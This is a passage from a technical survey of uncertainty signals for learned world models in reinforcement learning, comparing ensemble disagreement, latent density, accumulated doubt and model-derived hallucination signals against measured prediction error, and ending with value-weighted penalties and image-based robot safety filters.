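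From unfamiliar starts, disagreement began high but quickly fell to the level of the familiar starts, while the predicted positions moved further from the true ones. From familiar starts, disagreement stayed low, but the position error also grew. When the model received a new image before every prediction, the error stayed low for familiar starts and shrank for unfamiliar ones. Disagreement was therefore informative about single steps but did not track the error that accumulated over the rollout.

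In rollouts from 1,000 random starting states per trained model, the models also systematically overestimated the reward when they received no images, but predicted it accurately when they did. Berger and colleagues suggest that the imagined rollouts move toward latent regions that the training data support well, and that these regions seem to coincide with high-performing behavior in tasks that give frequent rewards.

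They call such a region an attractor. They looked for one by projecting the latent states of the best run on each task onto a plane and drawing the average direction of movement at each point. Rollouts from unfamiliar starts joined the main flow of the familiar ones. By contrast, an ordinary ensemble from the earlier Infoprop work, which predicts joint positions and velocities, became unstable after an unfamiliar start, and its disagreement stayed high. The researchers caution that these plots are qualitative and provide observations, not definitive findings. Two latent states can also look close on a plane but be far apart in the full latent space.

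Part of the fall in disagreement could be a selection effect, since states picked for their extreme disagreement tend to be followed by states with less. Some of the unfamiliar starts also came from imagined rollouts, so they may not match any situation a real robot would face. Neither point explains why position error also grew in rollouts from familiar starts, with no rise in disagreement.

Berger and colleagues suspect that the drift comes from how such models learn their latent space, and that better uncertainty estimates alone cannot fix it. The training targets may also contribute in a simpler way. Each target is the encoding of a recorded observation, so the network has only learned to output familiar states.

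### When rollouts drift away instead

The policy may also be part of the explanation. A policy trained to run chooses actions that normally lead back to running, and in these rollouts it reacted to the imagined state. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, used random actions instead. They used a Dreamer model to generate 48 rollouts of 40 steps, starting from real states of a simulated walker. The imagined states moved away from the recorded ones until they were twice as far from their neighbors as any recorded state was.

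*Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) compares two deterministic world models on the video game *Boxing*. Over long rollouts, one model's imagined states became much less like its training states than the other's did. However, the measure of dissimilarity compares whole distributions, so it can also rise when imagined states cluster in a small familiar region.

### Whether a latent density would notice

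In the fallen-robot example, a latent density would fail in the same way as disagreement. If a rollout moves toward regions with many recorded states, any score of how common the current imagined state is must improve. This is an inference from the mechanism, as Berger and colleagues did not test a density.

The closest test is in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026), which used five separately trained world models of a running cheetah. The models predict the features that a fixed image network extracts. Each model predicted five steps ahead, both for actions chosen by a policy and for random actions. In all ten cases, the imagined end states varied less than the real ones and moved toward the training data and away from the real trajectories. Distance to the training data would therefore have indicated less risk as the rollout diverged from the real trajectory. But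 the results did not meet a stricter criterion for an attractor that Vakalis had set in advance, and five steps is a short rollout. In tests on two other types of world model, distance alone also ranked errors less accurately than model disagreement did.

A density model over latent states can fail even before a rollout begins. Kwon and colleagues fitted such a model to latent states from expert driving without obstacles. The model assigned higher density to states with obstacles than to clear ones, for all three kinds of camera input they tried.

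### A trace of recent surprise

Both signals are computed separately for each state, so one remedy is to keep a record of earlier problems. *Reading the Room* (Aadithiyan, 2026) found that the memory h of a small RSSM already contains such a record, although the model was not trained to keep one. A linear probe could predict from h whether surprise was above its median. Surprise here is the difference between p and q, or how much a new observation changes the latent state the model had predicted.

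On a cart-pole task, the probe's output closely followed a discounted count of recent surprises:

C_t = Σᵢ 0.95^i · (1 if the step i steps ago was surprising, 0 otherwise)

Three surprising steps in a row give a count of 2.85, which falls to 1.71 after ten calm steps. This count explained 80% of the variation in the probe's output, compared with 52% for the current surprise alone.

The main experiment compared states with nearly the same surprise but very different errors in reconstructing the observation. Aadithiyan sorted normal and artificially noisy states into ten bands of similar surprise, then compared the 30% with the highest reconstruction error in each band with the 30% with the lowest. The average error was nine times as high in the first group. A second test measured how well each signal distinguished new inputs from familiar ones, with chance again at 0.5.

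| | Telling apart states with equal surprise | Detecting new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the memory | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Disagreement of five models | 0.55 | 0.97 |

The paper's abstract describes the ensemble's result on the first test as below chance, but 0.55 is slightly above it. Either way, disagreement detected novelty almost perfectly but barely distinguished the matched groups, while the probe did the reverse.

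These results come from models with about 12 million parameters, and the first test worked cleanly on only one of three tasks. The probe scored between 0.62 and 0.67 on a reaching task and between 0.32 and 0.40 on a pendulum task, meaning it ranked the pendulum groups in the wrong order. Aadithiyan traces the reversal to how the test defines its groups. Among pendulum states with equal surprise, those with a higher reconstruction error came after slightly fewer recent surprises.

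On the cart-pole, the probe's score correlated with how far imagined rollouts drifted from reality (0.39) and how much they overestimated reward (0.48). A planner can therefore treat a high score as a warning that a rollout is starting from a state where the model's predictions may be unreliable. The score is less suited to detecting drift later in the rollout, because measuring surprise requires a real observation and imagined steps have none.

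Giving less weight to rollouts with high scores made the agent's value estimates worse, and stopping those rollouts early made no reliable difference. The score helped the agent decide when to take a new observation, but a threshold on the previous step's surprise worked about as well on the cart-pole and slightly better on the pendulum. The probe was clearly better only on the reaching task, where it caught 54% of the most surprising steps, compared with 27% for the threshold.

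### Carrying doubt through the rollout

The Lucid World Model, the method that Wen and colleagues propose, calculates a doubt for each imagined step and lets it affect every later one. It requires discrete latent variables. In DreamerV3, for example, z consists of 32 variables with 32 possible classes each. For each variable, an ordinary model outputs one number per class and converts these numbers into probabilities that sum to 1, which discards their overall size. The Lucid World Model converts them into nonnegative amounts of evidence, e₁ to e_K, with a total of S. It then calculates

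u = W / (W + S)

P_i = (1 − u) · e_i / S + u / K

where u is the doubt, P_i is the predicted probability of class i, K is the number of classes and W is a constant, usually 2. With three classes and evidence of 6, 2 and 0, the doubt is 2/10 = 0.2 and the probabilities are about 67%, 27% and 7%.

If every state-action pair had its own table entry, the evidence would be the number of times each outcome occurred. The doubt would be 1 for a pair with no visits, 0.2 after 8 visits and 0.02 after 98. In this ideal case, the doubt at a single step indicates how familiar the state-action pair is.

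A neural network does not count visits, and ordinary training determines only the probabilities, not the total evidence. Wen and colleagues therefore add a penalty on evidence, which should keep the total low except where recorded transitions require a sharp prediction.

The new element is what happens along the rollout. Each step has a trust τ of about 1 − u, and the model multiplies these values:

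C_n = τ₁ · τ₂ · … · τ_n

Suppose an eight-step rollout has a doubt of 0.40 at steps 3 and 4 and the minimum of 0.01 elsewhere.

| Step | Doubt at this step | Accumulated trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 5 to 8 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

A signal that scores each state separately returns to normal at step 5, even though all the later states depend on two doubtful predictions. Accumulated trust stays low because it describes the path that led to an imagined state. This makes it a third kind of signal, since density and disagreement describe only the current state and action.

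High uncertainty at the first step would lower trust in the fallen robot's whole imagined recovery. MOReL's HALT state and the look-ahead rule that keeps the worst score on a path also preserve an early warning. None of these methods helps when no step triggers a warning, as in the rollouts that Berger and colleagues began from familiar states.

The planner uses accumulated trust to discount imagined rewards. It scores a plan as

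Σ_k γ^k · C_k · r_k + γ^H · C_H · v

where H is the length of the rollout, r_k is the predicted reward, and v is the estimated value of everything after the last step. This estimate comes from a separate network called the critic. Reward that the model cannot vouch for counts as zero. If rewards are negative, this makes a doubtful plan look better, the same problem that led PLUME's designers to rescale their rewards.

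Trust also affects training, because a doubtful step shifts weight from the rest of the rollout to the critic's estimate. In the example, the weight of the full eight-step rollout falls from 0.70 to 0.26. But the critic also learns from imagined rollouts. Wen and colleagues prove that it converges to the policy's value in the imagined world, whether or not any steps are doubted. If that world contains recoveries that never happen in reality, the critic's estimates will eventually reflect them.

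### Testing accumulated doubt

Wen and colleagues added their method to four existing world models and compared its single-step doubt with seventeen other signals, eleven in each of two tests. In the first test, they opened a sealed room in a maze and checked whether each signal was higher there than in the familiar part. The Lucid World Model scored between 0.77 and 0.96. With DreamerV3, all eleven alternatives scored below 0.5, including disagreement among three separately trained models, at 0.21. The new room had the same kind of walls as the rest of the maze, and these signals tended to be lower there than in the places the agent knew. The gap was smaller with EMERALD, where the best alternative scored 0.85 and the Lucid World Model 0.96.

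In the second test, the researchers replaced the actions in an imagined rollout with random ones and divided each signal's new value by its old one, so a ratio of 1 means the signal did not change. The table shows the results for the simulated walker.

| World model | Lucid doubt | Distance to the average training state | Distance to nearby training states | Disagreement of five predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
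| DreamerV3 | 1.30 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| R2-Dreamer | 3.11 | 2.45 | 1.14 | 1.33 |
| EMERALD | 3.13 | 2.08 | 1.42 | 1.53 |
| OC-STORM | 5.62 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 4.18 |

The Lucid World Model reacted most in all 16 combinations of world model and task. On DreamerV3, both familiarity signals and the disagreement signal barely moved. A larger ratio does not mean a better warning, because adding a constant to a signal changes the ratio but not how the signal ranks states. For example, a signal that rises from 1 to 2 has a ratio of 2, but adding 10 to every value lowers the ratio to 1.09. Random actions also do not necessarily make the model's predictions wrong.

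Another experiment measured the actual error of imagined steps. In each run, the model imagined 15 steps from each of 480 real states, and the researchers discarded the 20% of imagined steps with the lowest accumulated trust. On a cheetah task with camera images, this reduced the average error of the remaining steps by 32%, compared with 19% when they used single-step doubt. But errors grow with the length of a rollout, and accumulated trust can only fall, so it partly reflects how many steps have passed. On three tasks, discarding the latest steps worked about as well. To remove that effect, the researchers compared only steps at the same depth. Averaged over ten runs, accumulated trust then reduced the error by 11.0%, single-step doubt by 6.8% and the spread of the predicted probabilities by 3.6%. The experiment did not include a density estimate or an ensemble.

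The theory behind the doubt also has a gap, because the proofs treat each state-action pair separately, whereas a network shares its weights among all of them. The proofs also imply that doubt can reflect randomness, so television static could keep it high. With enough data, the doubt approaches K times the probability of the least likely of the K classes. If three outcomes have true probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, the doubt stays near 0.9 however often the agent has seen them, while a doubt based on visit counts would fall close to zero.

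Wen and colleagues found a modest effect on decisions in 50 runs of the survival game *Crafter*, each 1,000 steps long. The agent chose among eight imagined futures at each step, and weighting the rewards by trust lowered deaths from 4.08 to 3.80 per run. The difference was larger in the maze, but it comes from a single pair of runs, after the researchers had repainted part of a dead end. An agent that turned around when its doubt stayed high reached the goal in 190 steps, while the same agent without this rule took 362. The new paint had not moved any walls, so the agent's doubt came from a harmless change, and turning back helped because the passage led nowhere. If the goal had been behind the repainted walls, the same rule could have kept the agent from reaching it.

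## Measured comparisons of the signals with model error

The earlier examples show how each signal can fail. To measure how often it does, researchers compute the signal for many predictions of a trained model and compare it with the model's true errors. The results depend heavily on which predictions they test and how they define error.

### What a fair test needs

To measure a model's error, the tester has to know what would really have happened. A recorded transition contains the true next state, so it can serve as a test as long as the model did not train on it. An imagined step has no recording, so the tester needs a simulator. The tester can put the simulator into the imagined state, apply the same action and compare the next states, which gives the error of that single step. The tester can also start the simulator from the last real state and execute the whole sequence of actions,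 which gives the accumulated error.

These tests can give different results. In the fallen-robot example, a single-step test late in the rollout would start from a simulated robot that is already running. The measured error could be small even though the real robot is still on its back. Berger and colleagues found that model disagreement can likewise be a good signal of single-step error but a poor signal of drift over a long rollout.

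The test also needs inputs chosen by a planner, because held-out recordings reveal few of the model errors that a planner encounters when it searches for high predicted reward.

Finally, the tester should measure ranking and calibration separately. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orderings match, with 1 for the same order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for the reverse order. Suppose five predictions have errors of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 centimeters, and the signal estimates them at 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.04 centimeters. The rank correlation is 0.9, because only the last two are in the wrong order, but the estimates are roughly a hundred times too small. Similarly, Singh found that only 4.6% of the errors of the four-legged robot's published model at 100 steps were within the predicted spread, even though the rank correlation was 0.90.

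A planner that discards the most doubtful tenth of its imagined steps only needs the signal to rank those steps correctly. A planner that subtracts the signal from the reward also needs the signal's size to be right, up to a constant factor that λ can correct.

A high rank correlation can also hide the failures that matter most to a planner. Suppose a signal orders 1,000 predictions perfectly, except that it rates the ten worst ones as the ten safest. Its rank correlation is still 0.94. A planner that searches for overrated plans could easily end up with one of those ten. The largest errors are therefore worth checking separately to see whether the signal catches them.

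### Recordings and exploited models

In 2021, Lu and colleagues compared six penalties on D4RL recordings of two simulated robots, the two-legged runner HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. In one of their two tests, the transfer test, they trained an ensemble on one dataset and measured its errors in predicting the next state on recordings of the same robot controlled by other policies. For example, an ensemble trained on random movements might have to predict an expert's.

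The other test used policies that exploit the model. The researchers trained policies inside the model without any penalty, starting from several random seeds so that they would find different weaknesses. They selected the five policies whose returns the model overestimated most and recorded their imagined rollouts. They then loaded each imagined state and action into the simulator and compared the simulator's next state with the model's prediction. The simulator accepted nearly every imagined state, but the researchers had to clip a few extreme values.

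The table shows the rank correlation of three penalties with the squared error, averaged over the datasets.

| Penalty | Transfer, HalfCheetah | Transfer, Hopper | Exploited, HalfCheetah | Exploited, Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Largest pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted noise | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

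On Hopper, the penalties ranked errors about as well in exploited rollouts as in recordings. On HalfCheetah, all three ranked errors much less accurately in exploited rollouts, which a test on recordings alone would not have revealed. Lu and colleagues conclude that detecting the errors that arise in offline planning needs further work.

The total ensemble standard deviation did best, but it combines disagreement with predicted noise. The pairwise difference, which measures only disagreement, was within 0.04 of it in every column. Adding the noise probably did little harm because these simulators are deterministic.

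Some formulas for disagreement worked poorly. One penalty takes the variance of the log probabilities that the members assign to a predicted next state. Its correlations with model error ranged from 0.04 to 0.50. Another compares the whole distribution predicted by one member with that of the others, and its correlation never exceeded 0.22. Lu and colleagues suspect that such formulas are too sensitive to the estimated noise. Suppose a predicted state lies exactly at one member's mean and 0.01 from another's. The log probabilities the two members assign to that state differ by 0.005 if both predict a noise of 0.1, but by 50 if both predict a noise of 0.001.

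The ranking of the penalties also depends on how error is defined. In the HalfCheetah transfer test, predicted noise and pairwise difference ranked the squared error almost equally well, at 0.78 and 0.79. When the researchers measured error by how low a probability the model assigned to the true next state, the score for predicted noise rose to 0.87, while the score for pairwise difference stayed at 0.79. The rise is unsurprising because that probability depends directly on the noise the model predicts.

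### Large errors and distance from the data

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the penalties could detect the worst steps of an exploited rollout. They defined "worst" in two ways, by the size of the prediction error and by the straight-line distance from the imagined state-action pair to the nearest recorded one. As with the earlier probe scores, a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection.

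| Steps to detect | Pairwise difference, large errors | Pairwise difference, large distances | Ensemble standard deviation, large errors | Ensemble standard deviation, large distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 10% | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Highest 5% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Highest 1% | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Both penalties were better at detecting large errors than at detecting large distances, although the gap was small for the most extreme 1%. Disagreement is therefore more than a proxy for distance. Lu and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why planning with learned models succeeds, since the penalty lets a policy use unfamiliar steps that the models predict correctly.

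However, the researchers used distance only as a target to detect and did not test how well it ranked the errors, so the table cannot show which signal is better. A score of 0.93 can also come with many false alarms when the event is rare. For the largest 1% of errors, the pairwise difference had an average precision of 0.26, which means that about a quarter of the flagged steps had such an error, averaged over the possible alarm thresholds.

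In one Hopper rollout, the model made wrong predictions when the imagined states closely resembled the recordings, and accurate ones later, when the states were unlike the recordings. Errors in single rollouts tended to come in short spikes, after which predictions often became accurate again. Across 30,000 rollouts, however, median error and median distance from the recordings both rose with the number of steps in nearly every dataset.

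Large distances also tended to follow spikes in the error. A likely reason is that a wrong prediction puts the next imagined state far from the recorded data. A distance computed from the current state and action would then rise one step too late to warn of the error.

A distance can avoid this delay by including the predicted outcome. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *SUMO*, join the state s, the action a and the predicted next state s′ into one list of numbers and compute

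u(s,a,s′) = log(distance to a near neighbor among the recorded transitions + 1)

In the corridor where each push moves the robot 1 meter, suppose the recordings include a push from 5 to 6 meters, but the model predicts that this push ends at 9. The distance is zero for the state and action alone, but 3 meters with the outcome included, so u is log 4, or about 1.4. This signal could also help at the fork, where the ensemble members all predict an average position in the middle, but the recorded carts all ended up 1 meter to one side or the other.

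Qiao and colleagues report that their signal estimates uncertainty more accurately than the usual ensemble penalties and improves returns on D4RL when it replaces the penalty in MOPO and in a modified MOReL. They still use an ensemble to make predictions, but not to estimate their uncertainty. Their result is a reason not to dismiss distance-based signals, but it does not support using the density of states and actions alone, because much of the information may come from the next state, s′.

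### A direct comparison in world models

Vakalis compared disagreement and distance as predictors of error. The experiments used three types of world model on one task, making a simulated cheetah run. PreJEPA, whose imagined rollouts moved toward the training data in the previous section, predicts the features of a fixed image network. TD-MPC2 learns its latent states partly from rewards, while LeWorldModel learns to predict video without rewards. The models predicted five steps ahead, and the simulator executed the same actions to give the true outcome.

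The distance was a score in the model's features, related to the Mahalanobis distance, which divides a point's distance from the average of the data by how much the data vary in that direction. If the data vary by 10 units in one direction and 1 in another, a point 5 units from the average is ordinary in the first direction and very unusual in the second.

In PreJEPA, how well disagreement tracked model error depended heavily on the test inputs. When a policy trained for the task chose the actions, disagreement among five separately trained predictors had a rank correlation of 0.678 with the error. With random actions, the correlation was 0.027, which is indistinguishable from zero. Vakalis then varied the starting situations and the actions separately, in four steps each. Disagreement ranked errors less well as either one moved away from what the policy normally encountered. In this model,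 the signal was therefore weakest in unfamiliar situations, which are where a planner most needs a warning.

Vakalis also combined the two signals, giving equal weight to the disagreement percentile and the distance score. Within PreJEPA, this raised the rank correlation with the error by 0.024 compared with disagreement alone. Vakalis then tested whether the formula works more generally by applying it unchanged to three separately trained models of each of the other two types, across a range of starting situations and actions.

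| World model | Disagreement alone | Distance alone | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.521 | 0.756 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.140 | 0.388 |

Disagreement was clearly better than distance in both cases. The mix was slightly worse than disagreement alone, by 0.020 and 0.028, with 95% intervals that exclude zero, and it was worse for each of the three LeWorldModel models. Disagreement was much less accurate for LeWorldModel than for TD-MPC2, and its ranking for LeWorldModel was rather weak.

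A rough calculation explains why the mix failed. Suppose two signals vary by the same amount, correlate with the error at a and b, and correlate with each other at r. For ordinary linear correlations, their average then correlates with the error at

(a + b) / √(2 + 2r)

With the TD-MPC2 values, the average beats disagreement alone only if r is below about 0.40. With the LeWorldModel values, r would have to be below about −0.11, meaning that the distance tends to fall as disagreement rises, which is unlikely for two measures of unfamiliarity. A smaller weight on the distance might still have helped, but choosing that weight requires measured errors from the new model.

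Vakalis recommends using disagreement by default and retesting any added distance term for each type of model. The evidence for this advice comes from only one task and one distance measure, and both transfer tests used the same kind of design. Vakalis did not check whether either signal was calibrated or whether using it would improve a planner's return.

### Which errors the test counts

A model can also be accurate overall but wrong about the quantity that matters for the task. Vakalis examined this by briefly changing the cheetah's motor commands and comparing the real and predicted effects on its speed five steps later. For all three LeWorldModel models tested, the predicted effects were less accurate than assuming the change had no effect.

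The models' predicted change in features pointed in nearly the right direction overall, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match. But the part of that change that determined speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and about twice as large. These predictions would have scored well on a test that averages over all features, and a caution signal that follows the average error could also miss the mistake.

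Checking only a model's reward predictions can miss a serious failure. In five sizes of TD-MPC2, the error in predicted reward was small and nearly constant, while the error in other task-related quantities varied widely. Models with larger errors in those quantities tended to earn lower returns. The largest model had one of the best reward predictions but the worst predictions of the other quantities, and its return collapsed. These results come from five related models on one task, so they cannot establish a general rule.

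### Evidence that missing data cause errors

Data coverage may still matter a great deal, even if distance ranks errors worse than disagreement does. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) attribute hallucination mainly to gaps in the training data. They define a hallucination as a prediction that looks plausible but departs from the true dynamics.

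Their dataset, MMBench2, contains 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot control, navigation and arcade games. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and held out the other ten. The model compresses each image into a latent code and predicts the next code by denoising, gradually turning random noise into a prediction.

The researchers distinguish three failures. The image network may redraw an unfamiliar scene as a familiar one, for example by showing a maze with the wrong walls. The model may ignore the action. Or a rollout may contain an impossible event, such as a ball jumping back into play after a point in *Pong*. They propose three signals to predict these failures:

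- The round-trip residual decodes a predicted latent code into an image, encodes the image again and measures how much the code has changed.
- Flow instability measures how much the prediction still moves during the second half of denoising.
- Inter-seed variance repeats the denoising from different random noise, with the same past and action, and measures how far the results differ.

Inter-seed variance is measured across samples from a single model, unlike ensemble disagreement, which it resembles. Hansen and Wang interpret it as epistemic uncertainty, but it would be large at the fork even with a perfect model, as would the variance in *EpicWorldModel*.

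Each signal is divided by the typical amount of motion in the scene, because fast scenes raise all three. On about 9,000 held-out video sequences, each scaled signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 in absolute value with rollout quality. Quality here means how much closer the rollout came to the true video than a frozen copy of the last frame did.

The researchers also tested how well different signals detect two kinds of failure. They counted actions as ignored if shuffling them raised the prediction error by less than 10%, and a rollout as failed if it was no better than the frozen frame. They aggregated these results by task. A score of 0.5 again means chance performance.

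| Signal | Detects ignored actions | Detects failed rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Inter-seed variance | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Scene motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to nearest data | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of recorded frames | 0.596 | 0.534 |

The familiarity signals did worse than the model's own signals at detecting both kinds of failure, and the number of recorded frames was barely better than chance. But scene motion alone detected failed rollouts almost as well as the proposed signals. The definition of failure may explain this, because a frozen frame is hard to beat when little moves, so slow scenes count as failures more easily. Dividing by a small amount of motion also makes the signals larger in those scenes. The correlation of 0.80 may therefore partly reflect motion. The signals have a clearer advantage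 in detecting ignored actions.

The strongest evidence that coverage matters comes from changing the training data. The 20 tasks with the most frames supplied 26% of the training video, and the 20 with the fewest supplied 0.7%. Hansen and Wang trained the model further, sampling every task equally instead of every frame equally. They applied this rebalancing to the image network, the dynamics model or both, and gave each part the same amount of extra training. The table shows the changes from the original model in decibels, a logarithmic measure of image accuracy.

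| | Image network rebalanced | Dynamics model rebalanced | Both rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reconstructed images | +0.46 | −0.01 | +0.44 |
| Rollout accuracy compared with a frozen frame | +0.42 | +0.68 | +0.88 |

The reconstructions improved only when the researchers rebalanced the image network's data, so extra training alone does not explain that gain. Rebalancing the dynamics model's data as well as the image network's improved rollouts by 0.46 decibels, or about 10% less squared pixel error. With both parts rebalanced, all three proposed signals also fell. Shuffling the actions increased the model's error more than before, which shows that the model depended more on them.

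Rebalancing did not help on the ten held-out tasks because they had no data to rebalance. The model's rollouts were 12.4 decibels worse than a frozen frame before rebalancing and 12.5 worse after. The researchers then collected 50 trajectories per task and trained both the image network and the dynamics model on them. This made the rollouts better than a frozen frame by 2.7 decibels when a random policy collected the trajectories, 3.0 when the agent sought out situations with a high round-trip residual, and 3.9 when human players collected them.

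These experiments support the claim that missing data cause errors. They give weaker support to the claim that coverage matters more than the model's design or size, because the researchers trained only one main model, at one size.

### Why a density score can still rank errors badly

More data can reduce the error in every situation even if the situations with the least data have the smallest errors. For example, suppose the error is c/√n, where n is the number of recordings and c measures how hard the situation is to learn. More recordings then reduce the error in every situation, but the situations with the fewest recordings can still have the smallest errors if their c is small enough.

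| Situation | Recordings n | Difficulty c | Error | Error with four times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging pendulum | 25 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Straight corridor | 100 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Sliding door | 400 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Crowded ball game | 10,000 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Quadrupling the data halves every error, so coverage has a strong effect. But a signal that rates rarer situations as more dangerous ranks these four situations in the reverse of the correct order, a rank correlation of −1. Model disagreement could rank them correctly if the models differ more on situations that are harder to learn.

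MMBench2 has a similar imbalance. Atari games supply many of its frames, but some of these games vary greatly from one frame to the next, while the inverted-pendulum task hardly varies. A thousand frames therefore cover much more of the pendulum task than of one of those games.

The number of recordings is also a poor measure of how much a model can learn from them. In the experiment on held-out tasks, rollouts were only 0.7 decibels better than a frozen frame with 50 trajectories in which the agent did nothing, compared with 3.9 decibels better with 50 trajectories from human players. Unlike a count, a density over states and actions would show that the idle agent never tried most actions, but it would not show which of the missing actions are hard to predict.

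A planner usually compares steps within one task, where difficulty probably varies less than between a pendulum and an Atari game. Results aggregated by task may therefore understate how useful a density score is to a planner. On four tasks, Hansen and Wang mapped the round-trip residual against the position of the agent or a key object, and the residual was highest in rarely visited places, especially near the edges of the visited area. But Vakalis also compared signals within one task, and distance was still clearly the weaker signal.

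## From model error to harm, and planners that use both signals

Even a signal that ranked every model error correctly would not tell a planner which errors affect its return or cause harm.

### Weighing an error by its effect on value

Yu and colleagues give an exact formula for how model errors affect return. Let V(s) be the true value of a state, meaning the discounted reward that the policy will really earn from there. For each state and action, G is the difference between the value the model leads to and the value reality leads to:

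G(s,a) = average V(s′) under the model − average V(s′) in the real environment

If the model and the environment give the same rewards, then

predicted return − true return = Σₜ γ^(t+1) · (average G at step t of the imagined rollout)

To see why, suppose the policy runs in the model for the first j steps and in the real environment after that. Its return equals the true return when j is zero and approaches the predicted return as j grows. Raising j by one replaces one real transition with a predicted one, which changes the return by γ^(j+1) times the average G at that step. The formula adds up these changes. *MOPO* (2020) uses this formula, and *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025) builds on it for a medical application.

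Suppose a delivery robot drives along the edge of a loading dock, near a curtain that flaps in the wind. The model misplaces the curtain by half a meter, but the robot's future reward doesn't depend on the curtain, so G is 0. At another moment the model predicts that a wheel will stay 1 centimeter inside the edge, but it lands 1 centimeter beyond it. If the robot's value is 100 on the dock and −1,000 after a fall, G is 1,100. With γ = 0.99, that one error at the first step makes the predicted return 1,089 points too high.

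| | Error in the next state | G |
|---|---|---|
| Curtain | 0.5 m | 0 |
| Edge of the dock | 0.02 m | 1,100 |

A signal that tracked next-state error perfectly would rate the curtain 25 times as dangerous as the edge.

A designer can't compute G, because V depends on the real environment. Yu and colleagues replace it with an upper limit. If V never changes by more than L points per meter, G is at most L times the distance between the predicted and the real next state, at least when both are deterministic. But L must be large enough for the place where V changes fastest. At the dock, V drops by 1,100 points within 2 centimeters, so L is at least 55,000, and the limit for the harmless curtain error is at least 27,500 points.

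Yu and colleagues prefer a limit that assumes only bounded rewards and measures how much probability the model misplaces. It has a similar weakness, since it treats any two distinct deterministic predictions as completely different, whether they are a millimeter or a meter apart. In both versions, a single constant λ replaces the value differences, which gives the penalty λ·u.

*SeMOPO* (2024), a method for learning from low-quality recorded video, applies the formula only to the part of the state that matters for control. This could remove the curtain from the penalty, but it would not give the edge any extra weight. *MoMA* (2024) uses a mirrored formula, with values that a designer can compute from the learned model. However, it then averages over the states the policy really visits, which the designer doesn't know. And if the model predicts that the robot rolls on past the edge, the model's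 values don't drop there either.

### Familiar dangers

Suppose the robot's recordings contain 5,000 falls down the same staircase. The density there is high, every ensemble member correctly predicts the fall, and G is zero. Both caution signals are low because the model is accurate there, so a planner rewarded only for speed will take the stairs if they are the quickest way down. A planner that also gets a reward for familiar states will favor the stairs even more.

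To rule out such plans, Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give each step a cost c(s,a) next to its reward and require the expected total cost to stay below a limit C. They apply the same kind of formula to this cost, which leads to the constraint

expected sum of γ^t · (c(sₜ,aₜ) + κ·u(sₜ,aₜ)) ≤ C

Ideally, u never understates the model's error, and κ is large enough to cover that error's effect on future cost. Any policy that meets the constraint in the model then also stays below the limit in reality.

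When states and actions are few enough to count, Ma and colleagues set u to 1/√n for a state-action pair with n visits. Suppose a fall has a cost of 50, the limit is 10 and κ is 10. The stairs are familiar, with 5,000 visits, so their penalty is only 10/√5,000, or 0.14, but the cost of the fall alone exceeds the limit. An unfamiliar ramp has no predicted harm, but each step has only four visits and so adds a penalty of 5. Ignoring the discount, the planner may take one such step but not three.

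The theoretical value of κ can be so large that no policy meets the constraint. Ma and colleagues therefore adjust κ after every episode by α·(actual cost − C). With α = 0.1, C = 10 and an actual cost of 14, κ rises by 0.4. The adjustment requires feedback from the real environment, so a purely offline planner can't use it, and it makes the robot more careful only after the robot has exceeded its limit.

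### Safety filters that look ahead for both kinds of failure

A safety filter overrides another controller, which may be a learned policy or a person, when that controller's actions would lead to failure. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, a safety filter for robots with image-based world models. UNISafe counts a latent state z as a known failure if a classifier ℓ, trained on labeled recordings, scores it below zero, and counts a transition as an out-of-distribution failure if the disagreement u exceeds a threshold ε.

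The filter adds u to the latent state and gives this augmented state a safety margin:

margin(z,u) = min{ ℓ(z), k·(ε − u) }

where k is a positive scaling constant. Suppose a robot arm is pulling a block out of a wooden tower, as in the game Jenga, and k and ε are both 1.

| Imagined state | ℓ(z) | u | k·(ε − u) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The block slides out | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The tower topples in a way common in the recordings | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
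| The arm pushes in a way absent from the recordings | 0.6 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The second row shows a familiar danger, which only the classifier detects. In the third row, the world model predicts an intact tower, so the classifier detects no danger and only disagreement gives a warning.

To measure disagreement, Seo and colleagues train a separate ensemble of five or ten small networks to predict the next latent state. They take the entropy of the ensemble's combined prediction and subtract the average entropy of its members' predictions. This difference, called the Jensen-Rényi divergence, is zero if all members predict the same distribution, however noisy that distribution is. In the earlier driving example, the divergence is about 0.001 behind the taxi and 1.06 behind the snowplow.

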